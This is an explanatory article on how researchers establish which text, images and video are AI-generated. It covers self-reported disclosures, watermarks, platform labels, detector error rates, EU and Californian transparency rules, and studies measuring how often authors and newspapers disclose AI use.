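# Establishing which content is AI-generated when the evidence is self-reported

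## Why the origin of content is usually known only from someone's report

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a generative AI system produced, in whole or in part. It circulates alongside work that people made without such systems, and the finished item often gives no reliable sign of whether AI produced it. Researchers study it mainly to measure how common it is, for example by estimating the share of a platform's videos that comes from AI, or to test detectors. Detectors are programs that judge from the content itself whether AI produced it.

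Testing a detector and counting AI-generated content both depend on ground truth, the record of how each item was made. To test a detector, a researcher runs it on items of known origin and counts its mistakes. To count AI-generated content, a researcher can't watch every item being made, so they have to rely on labels, a detector or human judges, and they need ground truth for at least some items to measure how far off those methods are. A detector can't supply that ground truth. If a researcher sorts posts into "AI" and "human" with one detector and then tests a second detector on the result, the test measures only how well the two detectors agree.

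Careful inspection doesn't settle the origin of content either. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit of how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI content, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 500 posts. The team counted all synthetic content, including computer graphics and game footage, partly because annotators increasingly cannot tell advanced techniques apart by eye. The annotators could only note the likely technique.

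Knowing where an item came from usually depends on a report from someone who was present when it was made or from a company that handled it. Items that researchers made themselves and documented as they went are the exception, but they may not resemble what people actually post.

### The author, the provider and the platform

Suppose a travel agency generates a picture of a beach with an image model, removes a hotel from it in an ordinary photo editor and posts the result on Instagram. Three parties each hold part of the picture's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it afterwards.

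The agency is the author, so it knows the most about which model it used, what it asked for and how much it changed by hand. If it states that it used AI, that statement is a disclosure. The agency also has the most obvious reason to keep quiet. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which engagement fell for content with an AI label, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, relays a similar point from Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge. However, Meta, TikTok and YouTube all require disclosure, so an author who hides AI use risks trouble with the platform, though an author who set out to deceive has little to gain from disclosing it.

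The model provider, the company whose system produced the image, knows for certain that its system made it and can leave a trace in it. The trace can be a watermark, which is a hidden pattern that the provider's own software can later find, or C2PA metadata, which is signed information about a file's making that travels with the file under an industry standard. But once the agency downloads the image, the provider can no longer follow it. The provider doesn't know about the painted-out hotel or about images from other companies' models. Even a trace that survives may carry little information. According to Uuk, Anthropic's text watermark indicates how likely it is that its model Claude took part in the writing, but nobody can trace the mark to a person, an organisation or a chat.

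Providers also have commercial reasons not to mark their output. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Watermarking* that marking seems unlikely to serve a provider's business interests, since providers may expect it to put people off their tools. They cite OpenAI, which reportedly decided in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's text, partly for fear of losing usage. A company that marks its output while its rivals don't could lose customers to them, which is a reason to think voluntary marking would stay patchy.

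Instagram did not observe the picture being made. It has only the uploaded file, any traces still in it, and anything the agency declared on upload. Based on these, it may attach a platform label, a notice on the post that AI made or altered the content. Regulators expect platforms to label such content, but a label can reduce a post's audience, and a wrong label on a real photograph insults the photographer. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded outputs from ten popular AI tools, with standard provenance signals in place, and the platforms labelled 61% of the uploads. The platforms also commonly stripped out the signals afterwards, so an outside researcher who downloads such a post has less evidence than the platform had.

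These reports often overlap. A platform label may only repeat a box that the author ticked, or it may rest on the provider's metadata. When a post has both a caption disclosure and a platform label, a researcher can't treat them as independent evidence without knowing what triggered the label. The share of labels applied by platforms rather than creators also changes over time. In a June 2025 audit of Instagram and TikTok by the research group AI Forensics, creators had applied most of the labels, whereas Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms applied a greater share in 2026 than in earlier audits.

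### Measuring with incomplete labels

An invented example illustrates the terms that describe how well labels and detectors work. In this example, AI produced 200 of 1,000 posts, and 80 of those 200 carry a label. No human-made post is labeled. A detector then examines all 1,000 posts.

| | AI-generated, labelled | AI-generated, unlabelled | Human-made | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the post | 76 | 84 | 24 | 184 |
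| Detector leaves it unflagged | 4 | 36 | 776 | 816 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of a defined body of content that is AI-generated, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of AI-generated items that the detector flags, here 160 (76 plus 84) out of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of human-made items that it does not flag, here 776 out of 800, or 97%, which makes the false positive rate 3%. The labelling rate is the share of AI-generated items that carry a given label, here 80 out of 200, or 40%.

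The researcher doesn't have this table. The two middle columns merge into one group of 920 unlabelled posts, because nobody has reported their origin. If the researcher tests the detector on the labelled posts alone, it catches 76 of 80, so its sensitivity looks like 95% when the true figure is 80%. This is selection bias, the error that arises when labelled items differ systematically from unlabelled ones. In the example, the unlabelled AI posts are harder to detect. That is plausible, because someone who edits a picture until it passes for a photograph has less reason to disclose that it was AI-generated. The bias could also run the other way, if the unlabelled posts were mostly careless spam that any detector would catch. The researcher can't tell from the labels which is the case.

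The size of the labelled group matters as well as its make-up. If people labelled at random, there would be no selection bias, and the 80 labelled posts would be a fair sample for measuring sensitivity. But counting only those posts would still put the share of AI posts at 8% instead of 20%, because only 40% of the AI posts are labelled.

### Why a missing label proves so little

It is tempting to treat unlabelled posts as human-made. In the example, 120 of the 920 unlabelled posts came from AI, or 13%. Knowing that a post has no label has moved the chance that AI made it from 20% to 13%, which is a small step. In general, if prevalence is *p*, the labelling rate is *r* and no human-made item carries a label, the AI share of the unlabelled items is

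*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

The missing label becomes strong evidence only when *r* is close to 1, in other words when nearly everything from AI carries a label.

Actual labelling rates are much lower. The June 2025 audit by AI Forensics found AI-generated content in roughly 25% of the top search results for common hashtags unrelated to AI. About half of that content was labelled on TikTok, and under a quarter on Instagram. If the 25% figure held on each platform, about 14% of unlabelled posts on TikTok and 20% on Instagram were AI-generated, so a reader could learn almost nothing from a missing label on Instagram.

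Labelling rates may be lowest where a wrong guess about origin does the most harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts using keywords tied to AI and to risks such as election interference. Their experts annotated 500 posts and identified the deepfakes among them, meaning realistic synthetic media that a viewer could take for real. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, and the platform had labelled only 33% of them. Some of the others may have carried a creator's own disclosure, which this figure does not count.

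Text has the same problem at the provider's end. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives detection rates for OpenAI's watermark on passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. When the test is set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked text, it catches about 80% of watermarked passages. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%, and the rest look like unmarked text. Many honest users routinely do light rewriting of this kind.

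Counting the unlabelled posts as human also makes the detector look less accurate than it is. In the example, the detector flags 108 of the 920 unlabelled posts, and 84 of those 108 are AI-generated. A researcher who counts all 108 as false alarms would calculate a specificity of 88%, when the true figure is 97%.

### Who now has to report

Until recently most reporting was voluntary. Fábrega and colleagues gathered 43 bills and laws on marking or tracing AI content, most of them American, from January 2022 to the start of January 2025. Only seven had become law. The European Union, China and California have since brought legal duties into force, which change the incentives described above, at least in principle.

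The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes separate duties for providers of AI systems and for deployers, the people or bodies that use those systems professionally. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise the output as AI-generated. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark to meet this duty, because viewers must be able to see the disclosure without any special tool.

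The disclosure duty exempts people who act in a purely personal capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues expect this exemption to cover a large share of social media users, and it removes much of the legal pressure on the party that knows most about an item. The travel agency with its beach picture is a business, so it isn't exempt, but it only has to disclose if the picture counts as a deepfake.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, with one delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, gave providers of systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

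That period has now ended. Providers of the older systems must also mark their output or face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower) (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported that common EU standards for marking and detection were still in draft (*欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026). National authorities do most of the enforcement, and Poland's, the first in the EU to be fully set up, began work only on 28 October.

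The date of an item therefore matters to a researcher. The Commission does not require anyone to go back and label content from before 2 August 2026. Content from the following four months may lawfully lack a mark if it came from an older system. Even after 2 December, content may lack a required mark because the provider is late or the mark did not survive editing. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), from early October, calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations" and describes a phased start. Rijo reports that OpenAI would mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks, while developers using its API could opt in. Text that ChatGPT writes for users outside the EU may carry no watermark.

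The AI Act's marking duty does not apply to platforms as such. A different EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one suitable measure but does not strictly require it.

Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling rules have required AI services to add visible labels and hidden metadata, and platforms to check uploads for that metadata.

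California's first requirements took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Under these rules, described in Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), AI services with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible disclosure, and provide a free public tool for checking content. The disclosure requirements do not cover text. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must also detect provenance data in the content they distribute and show users whether AI made or altered it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*.

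## Deciding what counts as AI-generated

Laws, platform rules and researchers define "AI-generated" differently. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four publicly crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. That figure includes pages where a model only edited a person's text, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote a quarter of the web. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that nobody can interpret a detector's sensitivity or specificity before deciding which items count as AI-generated.

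A researcher has to choose a unit and a threshold in advance. The unit is whatever receives a single label, such as a post, page, passage or file. The threshold is how much AI involvement, or what kind, makes a unit count as AI-generated.

### Choosing the unit and the threshold

Suppose ten web pages have ten equally long paragraphs each, and a model wrote one paragraph on every page. Three different prevalence figures are correct, depending on the definition. Prevalence is 100% if the unit is the page and any AI text counts, 10% if the unit is the paragraph, and 0% if the unit is the page but a model must have written most of it.

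Labels also differ in how much content they cover. A watermark applies to a passage of text, C2PA metadata to a single file, a platform label to a post, and an author's disclosure usually to a whole work. When an Instagram post with five pictures carries one label, a researcher can't tell which pictures it refers to. Rijsbosch and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding posts with several pictures or videos. They also classified only the visual content, so a real video with a cloned voice would not count as manipulated in their data.

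The cutoff for counting a work as AI-generated can greatly change a study's estimate of how common such works are, even when it is fairly safe to say that one group does worse than another. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses a detector to measure how much of each book looks AI-written, and calls a book "substantial AI text" when the detector flags more than 25% of it. That definition covers 20.0% of titles, compared with 24.9% at a 10% cutoff and 15.0% at a 50% cutoff. The paper's main comparison depends less on the cutoff, because AI-heavy books have a smaller share of sales than of titles at every cutoff.

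### Process, share of words and effect

Some definitions depend on how a person used AI. Machine-learning conferences have rules of this type, but the rules differ. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) compare two of them in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*. NeurIPS 2026 doesn't require authors to disclose routine language editing, while ICLR 2026 requires them to disclose any use of a language model, so a paper polished by a model would need a disclosure only at ICLR.

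Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia conclude that the label should depend on the policy in force. In their example, one peer reviewer writes a full assessment and then has a model correct the English, which most conferences allow. Another pastes a confidential manuscript into a chatbot, which breaks the rules, and then writes every word of the review by hand. A detector would be more likely to flag the permitted review. This is a strong argument when someone may face a penalty. It matters less to a researcher who only wants to count AI text, but who still needs to know which rule an author was following before treating a missing disclosure as a sign of human work.

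Other definitions count words, which seems more objective but requires a record of who wrote each word, and a text may have passed back and forth between a person and a model several times. Counting words can also give odd results. *Who Wrote This?* includes the case of a writer who accepts an AI-generated outline but writes every sentence, so the AI share of the words is zero even though AI shaped the whole argument. A machine translation counts as 100% AI-generated, although a person supplied all the ideas.

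Without a record, researchers have to estimate AI's share from the finished text. *MixDetect* (2026) tries to locate AI editing word by word. Its tests include drafts that people revised by hand, to check that it detects AI editing and not just any revision. Light AI editing is hard to detect even when a whole document is assessed. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) describes a classifier that uses 14 features of writing style to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. It correctly classified 89.2% of the AI-generated texts, but misclassified 31.9% of the AI-edited texts as human and 5.5% as AI-generated. A study that relies on such a classifier would probably undercount AI editing.

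A third approach classifies content by whether the audience could mistake it for something it isn't. Deepfake law does this, and the platforms' rules for creators work roughly the same way.

### The same texts under different definitions

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how the choice of definition affects detectors. They had 99 people write short texts in an editor that logged every edit, prompt and model reply. Each person wrote one text alone and then others with a model that could continue or revise the text on request. The team excluded texts containing longer passages pasted from elsewhere, which left 362 texts averaging 459 words. Because the logs showed where each word came from, the team could label the same texts under different definitions.

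They then ran ten detectors. The table shows the two commercial ones, GPTZero and Pangram. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most of the AI-generated items and most of the items it flags are AI-generated.

| What counts as AI | False positive rate, GPTZero | False positive rate, Pangram | F1, GPTZero | F1, Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document with at least half its words from the model | 11.5% | 15.5% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
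| A sentence with at least half its words from the model | 18.1% | 33.5% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| A stretch of text whose word pairs don't occur in a collection of human writing | 37.1% | 41.9% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| An AI sentence that directly answers the assignment or holds a key idea | 50.0% | 56.1% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| An AI sentence, unless the writer had only asked for language polishing | 54.3% | 60.1% | 0.26 | 0.25 |

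The most telling comparison is between the sentence row and the polishing row, which use the same texts and unit but different labels. When a writer asks the model to polish a sentence and the model replaces most of the words, that sentence is AI-generated under one definition and human under the other. The detector flags it either way, because its only input is the text. Labeling these sentences as human nearly doubles Pangram's false positive rate.

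The eight other detectors did badly throughout. Most of them flagged nearly every human document, and the median F1 for documents, 0.743, is what a program would score by always answering "AI". The commercial detectors' errors are partly due to how the team scored their answers. Both can answer "mixed", but the team counted every answer other than "human" as AI. If Pangram correctly called a text with 30% AI words "mixed", that would have counted as a false positive at the 50% threshold.

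Dycke and colleagues also varied the document threshold from 10% to 90% for one detector, which scores how predictable a text is to a language model. Between 10% and 50%, the range they consider typical, the detector's F1 changed by 0.07 on their own texts and by as much as 0.8 on SenDetEx, an existing test collection. Most texts in SenDetEx have less than 40% AI words, so few still count as AI at the higher thresholds. Two other test collections don't state their threshold, and every document the team examined in them was labelled "AI", including some with no AI words left.

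The volunteers worked under laboratory conditions and without the chat window that most people use, so the mix of polishing and drafting may differ in ordinary writing. A different mix could change the error rates, but relabelling would still affect them.

### The European Commission's line and the platforms' line

Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires marking by providers and disclosure by deployers, also needs a threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, are the official attempt to set one. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

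The marking duty covers content that mixes human and AI material, as well as content that is entirely artificial. It does not cover "standard editing", such as correcting grammar, cropping, adjusting colours slightly, reducing noise or blurring faces. Editing goes beyond this when it materially changes the meaning, style or intent. The Commission's examples are summaries, paraphrases that change style and structure, and face replacement. The Commission also excludes source code and very short outputs such as image captions. The hard cases lie between "minor stylistic polishing", which is exempt, and a change of style, which isn't. For example, two careful annotators could easily disagree about a paragraph that a model has made more formal.

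The Commission breaks the legal definition of a deepfake into four criteria, all of which must hold. The content must (i) appreciably resemble (ii) existing (iii) persons, objects, places, entities or events, and (iv) falsely appear authentic or truthful. "Existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented beach can meet this criterion but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The deployer must consider the less digitally skilled people in the likely audience as well as the average viewer.

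Photorealistic content is more likely to count as a deepfake, but not all of it does. A film in which real actors perform in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake, since the audience doesn't expect the scenery to be authentic. An advertisement is a deepfake if AI makes the product look better than it is. The travel agency from the previous section would therefore very probably have to disclose that its beach was generated if it used the picture to sell holidays at a real resort.

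Platforms have made realism the main test for creators. Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded the rules in August 2026:

- TikTok's rule covers AI-generated or significantly edited content with realistic-looking scenes or people.
- YouTube's covers the use of AI to generate photorealistic content or alter it meaningfully.
- Instagram's covers photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, including material altered without AI, but no still images.
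- X has no such requirement.

These rules cover some content that the Commission's criteria exclude, and omit some that the criteria include. A photorealistic flying sphinx falls under the wording of YouTube's rule but isn't a deepfake in EU law. A generated photograph of a politician at an event that never happened is a deepfake, yet Instagram doesn't require its creator to label it. A researcher who uses creators' labels on Instagram to find deepfakes therefore can't tell whether an unlabelled still image is one.

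The difference narrows when people apply the legal criteria by eye. Annotators reviewing thousands of unfamiliar posts can't compare each one with the real person or place it resembles. Rijsbosch and colleagues had their annotators judge whether the content realistically imitated a genuine recording, which for camera footage means photorealism.

### One article in four versions

A news site in the EU might publish an 800-word article about a town council's decision, and Anthropic's model Claude could contribute to it in several ways. A journalist could write the article and have Claude correct the grammar, or write it in Polish and have Claude translate it into English. Claude could also draft the article from the journalist's outline, or write all of it given only the topic.

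| Version | Author must declare any AI use | EU visible label | Claude's watermark | Three-way detector, if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread | Yes | No | Probably too weak to find | Human |
| Translated | Yes | Apparently yes, unless a person reviews it | Yes | Human |
| Drafted from an outline | Yes | Yes, unless a person reviews it | Yes | Mixed or AI |
| Wholly written by Claude | Yes | Yes, unless a person reviews it | Yes | AI |

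The disclosure column follows ICLR's rule. Under the NeurIPS rule the proofread version would change to "no".

In the EU column, the label depends on what happens after the text is written. A council decision is a matter of public interest, so AI text about it needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The review must cover the substance and include fact-checking, so a spell-check isn't enough. If an AI system rewrites the article after the editor approves it, the exemption lapses. Two identical articles can therefore have different labels if an editor checked only one.

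Translation is hard to classify. The Commission lists AI translation as standard editing, which exempts it from the provider's hidden mark. But it also lists translations among the texts that need no visible label if a person has reviewed them, which suggests that unreviewed translations do need one. Anthropic marks translations anyway because, according to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude chooses every word of a translation, whereas in proofreading it may change too few words for the mark to be detectable. The watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

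The detector column uses the definitions in *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written peer reviews. "Human" includes text that a person wrote and a tool then polished or translated, and "AI" includes text that a model wrote and a person then edited. "Mix" requires substantive content from both. The outline version is mixed if the outline contained the facts and arguments, and AI if it was a few headings. Another three-class detector might use "AI-edited" as its middle class, which would include the proofread article.

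If the news site published equal numbers of all four versions, the AI share would be 100% by author disclosure and 75% by watermark. It could be from 0% to 75% by EU label, depending on how much the editors reviewed. If the outlines were detailed, the share would be 25% by a perfect three-way detector, or 50% counting mixed texts.

### Labels with more than two values

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) suggests describing AI's role along several dimensions instead of giving a yes or no, for anything from a whole document down to a paragraph. The basic version has three dimensions, called Form, Generation and Evaluation, and a longer version adds Intent, Control and Traceability. An author could then report that a model generated a paragraph, that a person checked it and that the prompts still exist. This is far more informative than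 "AI was used", but it takes authors a lot of work, and the only worked example is the article itself. An outside researcher with only the finished text couldn't fill in most of the dimensions.

The EU's planned icons are simpler. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes two from a March 2026 draft of the code of practice that accompanies Article 50. "AI generated" was for content with no human-created elements and no human control beyond prompting, and "AI modified" was for existing human work partly altered with AI. An article that a model drafted and an editor then rewrote fits neither description well.

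### What to write in the codebook

A codebook is the set of written instructions that annotators follow. It should let another team label the same items the same way, and let later users change the definition without starting again. That second aim favours fine categories, since a researcher can always merge them afterwards but can't split a plain "AI" label. For text, the codebook needs at least the following:

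- State the unit, and say what to do when it contains several things, such as a post with five pictures or a video with a generated voice.
- Record the kind of AI involvement in separate categories: none known, correction, translation, rewriting, drafting from a person's points, and writing from a short prompt. Add "unknown".
- Give the threshold as a number or a named category, and report the main result at a stricter and a looser threshold too.
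- List the edits that don't count, and mention translation by name.
- Record the evidence for each label (a disclosure, a log, a watermark, the annotator's own impression) in its own column, along with the rule the author was following if there was one.
- Say what annotators should do when in doubt, and how "unclear" items enter the totals.

For images and video, Rijsbosch and colleagues have published a full codebook that a new study could adapt. Annotators first decide whether the content is fully generated or manipulated, partly generated or manipulated, shows no signs of either, or is unclear. A short generated segment is enough for "partly". They also note the likely technique, then apply the four deepfake criteria, and then record any visible AI notice in the picture. They ignore such notices when judging whether something is a deepfake, because the team wanted to measure how often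 deepfakes are labelled, and a label could otherwise affect what counts as one.

Annotators using this codebook label content as AI-generated only when the signs are clear. Once they have done so, they lean towards "deepfake" when in doubt, judging the content as a viewer with little digital experience would after watching it once at normal speed. Reversing either rule would change the number of deepfakes found in the same posts. The team refined the rules over several rounds on posts outside the final sample, because the Commission's guidelines were often not concrete enough to cover the variety of things people post. Even then, agreement between annotators was only moderate to substantial.

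## Collecting authors' and creators' own disclosures

A disclosure is the easiest evidence of origin to collect, because someone has already written the sentence, ticked the box or added the tag. It can also contain details that no hidden mark records. For example, *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026), a study of economics working papers, discloses that Google's Gemini 4 Argon drafted the text, that Anthropic's Claude Fable coordinated the revision and edited it, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped with the code. That is enough detail to classify the paper under almost any definition of "AI-generated". Most disclosures are far vaguer, and most AI use probably goes undisclosed.

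### Where disclosures appear

Disclosures appear in several places in academic papers. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) found that they were typically at the end of the introduction, in the acknowledgements or in a section of their own. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals and found that 3,556 required disclosure. Most of these require it in the methods section, just before the references or in the acknowledgements. A few require it in the cover letter or the submission system, where outside researchers can't see it.

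Authors don't reliably follow journals' instructions on where to disclose AI use. In *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a study of journal editors in health professions education, one editor whose journal suggests the methods section couldn't recall seeing a statement there.

On news sites and blogs, a disclosure may be in the byline, in a note at the end of the article or on a policy page that covers the whole site without identifying any particular article.

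Some online stores ask sellers to disclose AI-generated content. Amazon requires people who self-publish books to report AI-generated text, images and translations, but exempts work that AI only helped to improve. The answer goes to Amazon and doesn't appear on the book's page. The games store Steam asks developers a similar question and shows their description of the AI content to buyers, so a researcher can collect it.

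On social media, creators disclose AI use by adding hashtags such as #AIart to their captions. These are separate from the toggles that platforms offer at upload. The hashtags are easy to search for, but people also put them on tutorials, jokes and complaints about AI art, so somebody has to check which posts are disclosures.

Programmers' disclosures are in the history of changes to their code, often because a tool put them there.

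### Finding disclosures in bulk

Searching for set phrases is the quickest method and misses the most. *AI Content Disclosure Adoption* (2026), from the detector company Originality.ai, reports a search of web pages' source code for seven English phrases, such as "was written with AI". The search found them on 236 domains in May 2026 and 278 in June. It would miss a disclosure worded "produced using ChatGPT", or one in Polish. A page can also match by accident, for example if it reviews a novel that "was written with AI".

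Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, searched only the acknowledgements of articles in the medical journal JAMA Network Open for ten names, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and checked every match by hand. The manual check removes false matches, but the search would still have missed the disclosure of an author who thanked "an AI language tool" without naming it.

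A language model can read whole papers instead. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract disclosures from 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. On 100 papers that people had also checked, the model found the disclosures without error but was a little less accurate at sorting them by task, with an F1 of 0.91.

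De Bie collected disclosures by hand, opening all 152 new papers in two mathematical subjects on the preprint site arXiv during one week in September 2026. De Bie had planned to cover two weeks but found it too time-consuming.

Whichever method a researcher uses, three kinds of paper need separate codes. The first is papers that state that no AI was used. Six of the 67 papers with an AI statement in De Bie's set did so, and counting all 67 would have overstated disclosed use. The second is papers that mention AI only because they study it, which Fourie's coding separates from papers whose authors used it. The third is papers whose text the software couldn't read, which belong under "missing" rather than "no disclosure".

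The collection date also matters, because authors revise preprints. De Bie requested a statement by email for all 152 papers, and several authors promised to add one in their next version. A researcher who downloaded the same papers two months later would probably find a higher disclosure rate, even though the authors had not changed how they worked.

### How often people disclose

The table gives two rates. The first is the share of all items that disclose AI use. The second is the same share among only the items whose text shows signs of AI, according to a detector or a statistical estimate.

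| Content | How the researchers found disclosures | Share of all items that disclose AI use | Share of items with signs of AI that disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 submissions (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Model reads the paper | 64% | Not measured |
| EMNLP 2025 accepted papers (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Model reads the paper and its checklist | 40% | Not measured |
| Mathematics preprints, two subjects, September 2026 (De Bie) | Reading by hand | 40% | Not measured |
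| Economics working papers (Fourie) | Full-text search, then classification in context | About 20% in July–October 2026 | About 1 in 8, all papers since 2023 |
| JAMA Network Open, January 2022 to March 2025 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | Product names in the acknowledgements | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| 75,172 journal papers since 2023 (He and Bu) | Methods and acknowledgements sections | 0.1% | About 1 in 40 in early 2025 |

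Overall disclosure rates range from 0.1% to 64%, and much of that spread comes from differences in disclosure rules, dates and search methods. ICLR's disclosure rule is strict, and many of the medical articles date from before ChatGPT. He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements, although they found in their own review of policies that many journals ask for the statement just before the references. Their count of 76 disclosing papers is therefore probably too low.

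Disclosure rates can differ sharply even within one field. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles, or 2.5%, and a single journal published 24 of the 51.

Mathematics shows how fast a rate can move. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, a short analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the share rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. De Bie's 40% followed in September, though for only two subjects. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine (November 2026) in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

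AI had become much better at mathematics over those months, so increased use surely explains much of the rise in disclosure. But mathematicians were also under growing pressure to disclose, some of it from De Bie's emails to around 300 authors. The disclosure rate alone can't show how much each contributed.

Disclosure rates among items with signs of AI are only a rough measure of honesty, because some of those items may be human-written. In the JAMA Network Open study, the detector flagged 195 of 7,251 articles, and six of those disclosed AI use. The same detector had flagged up to 2.2% of articles in any month before generative AI tools became popular, and most of those were probably false alarms. If the false positive rate was 1% throughout, about 73 of the 195 articles were human-written, and the disclosure rate among the rest was about 5% instead of 3%.

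The detector flags the prose of only about one in seven economics papers that disclose AI use, and only about one in eight flagged papers includes a disclosure. Fourie's explanation for the small overlap is that four in five disclosures concern coding, data or analysis, which leave no trace in an introduction, while an author who used AI for light editing may not think it worth mentioning. A missing disclosure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an author is hiding something.

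### The audit of American newspapers

The best-known figure on undisclosed AI use comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 4.0% mixed, about 9% in total (17,059 articles).

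The team then searched 200 flagged articles by hand for disclosures, each from a different newspaper. Seven (3.5%) disclosed AI use. Given the sample size, the true rate for articles chosen this way could plausibly be from about 2% to 7%. Only 14 of the 200 newspapers had a public policy on AI, and two of those banned it.

This disclosure rate depends on the detector, because the study used Pangram to select the sample. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the technical report that introduced Pangram, and the company benefits from evidence that AI text is common and hidden. The study's checks are therefore worth examining closely, and they are better than in most studies of this kind. Among 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers published before December 2022, Pangram flagged five, or 0.1%. If that rate holds for local news, about 190 of the 17,059 flagged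 articles are false alarms, too few to change the result much.

The other check is weaker. On a balanced set of 1,000 articles, the rival detector GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" verdicts but only 78.4% of its "AI" verdicts. Russell and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how each detector treats mixed text. Of the flagged articles, 43% are mixed, and some of these may be a reporter's own work with AI edits that few newsrooms would think to disclose. We can't tell from the sample how often fully AI-written articles carry a notice.

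Sampling one article per newspaper also matters because it gives a weekly with one flagged story the same weight as a large chain with hundreds. Some owners, such as Advance Publications, disclose AI use for particular kinds of article. Pangram flagged 81% of Advance's weather reports. If the heaviest users are also the most likely to add a standard notice, a random sample of flagged articles would have a disclosure rate above 3.5%. The rate would still have to be many times higher before readers could rely on a notice.

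Political advertising appears more open about its use of AI. Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026) that the Wesleyan Media Project, an American research group that tracks election advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026, and that more than 70% did not disclose it. The true share without a disclosure is probably higher, because researchers could count only videos they recognised as AI-made, and a skilful fake is easier to miss without a disclosure.

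### Compulsory forms and automatic credits

Of De Bie's 152 papers, 85 have no AI statement, and nothing shows whether their authors used AI. If authors had to say whether they had used AI before they could submit, all 152 would carry a yes or a no. Amazon, Steam and a growing number of academic publishers require this. Springer has told the editors of a journal on whose board De Bie serves that it will make AI statements obligatory for all new submissions by the end of 2026. If disclosure rates in its journals jump in 2027, the increase may be due entirely to the new requirement.

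Making a disclosure question compulsory turns some missing data into false data, because some authors who would have left out a statement will now tick "no". The meaning of an answer also depends on the question's wording, and Steam developers and Amazon authors answer different questions. Even conferences with established disclosure rules don't get a disclosure from everyone. ICLR required a declaration both in the paper and on the submission form, yet Mohapatra and Pruthi found no disclosure in 36% of the submitted papers. They had no access to the forms, so some of those authors may have declared AI use there.

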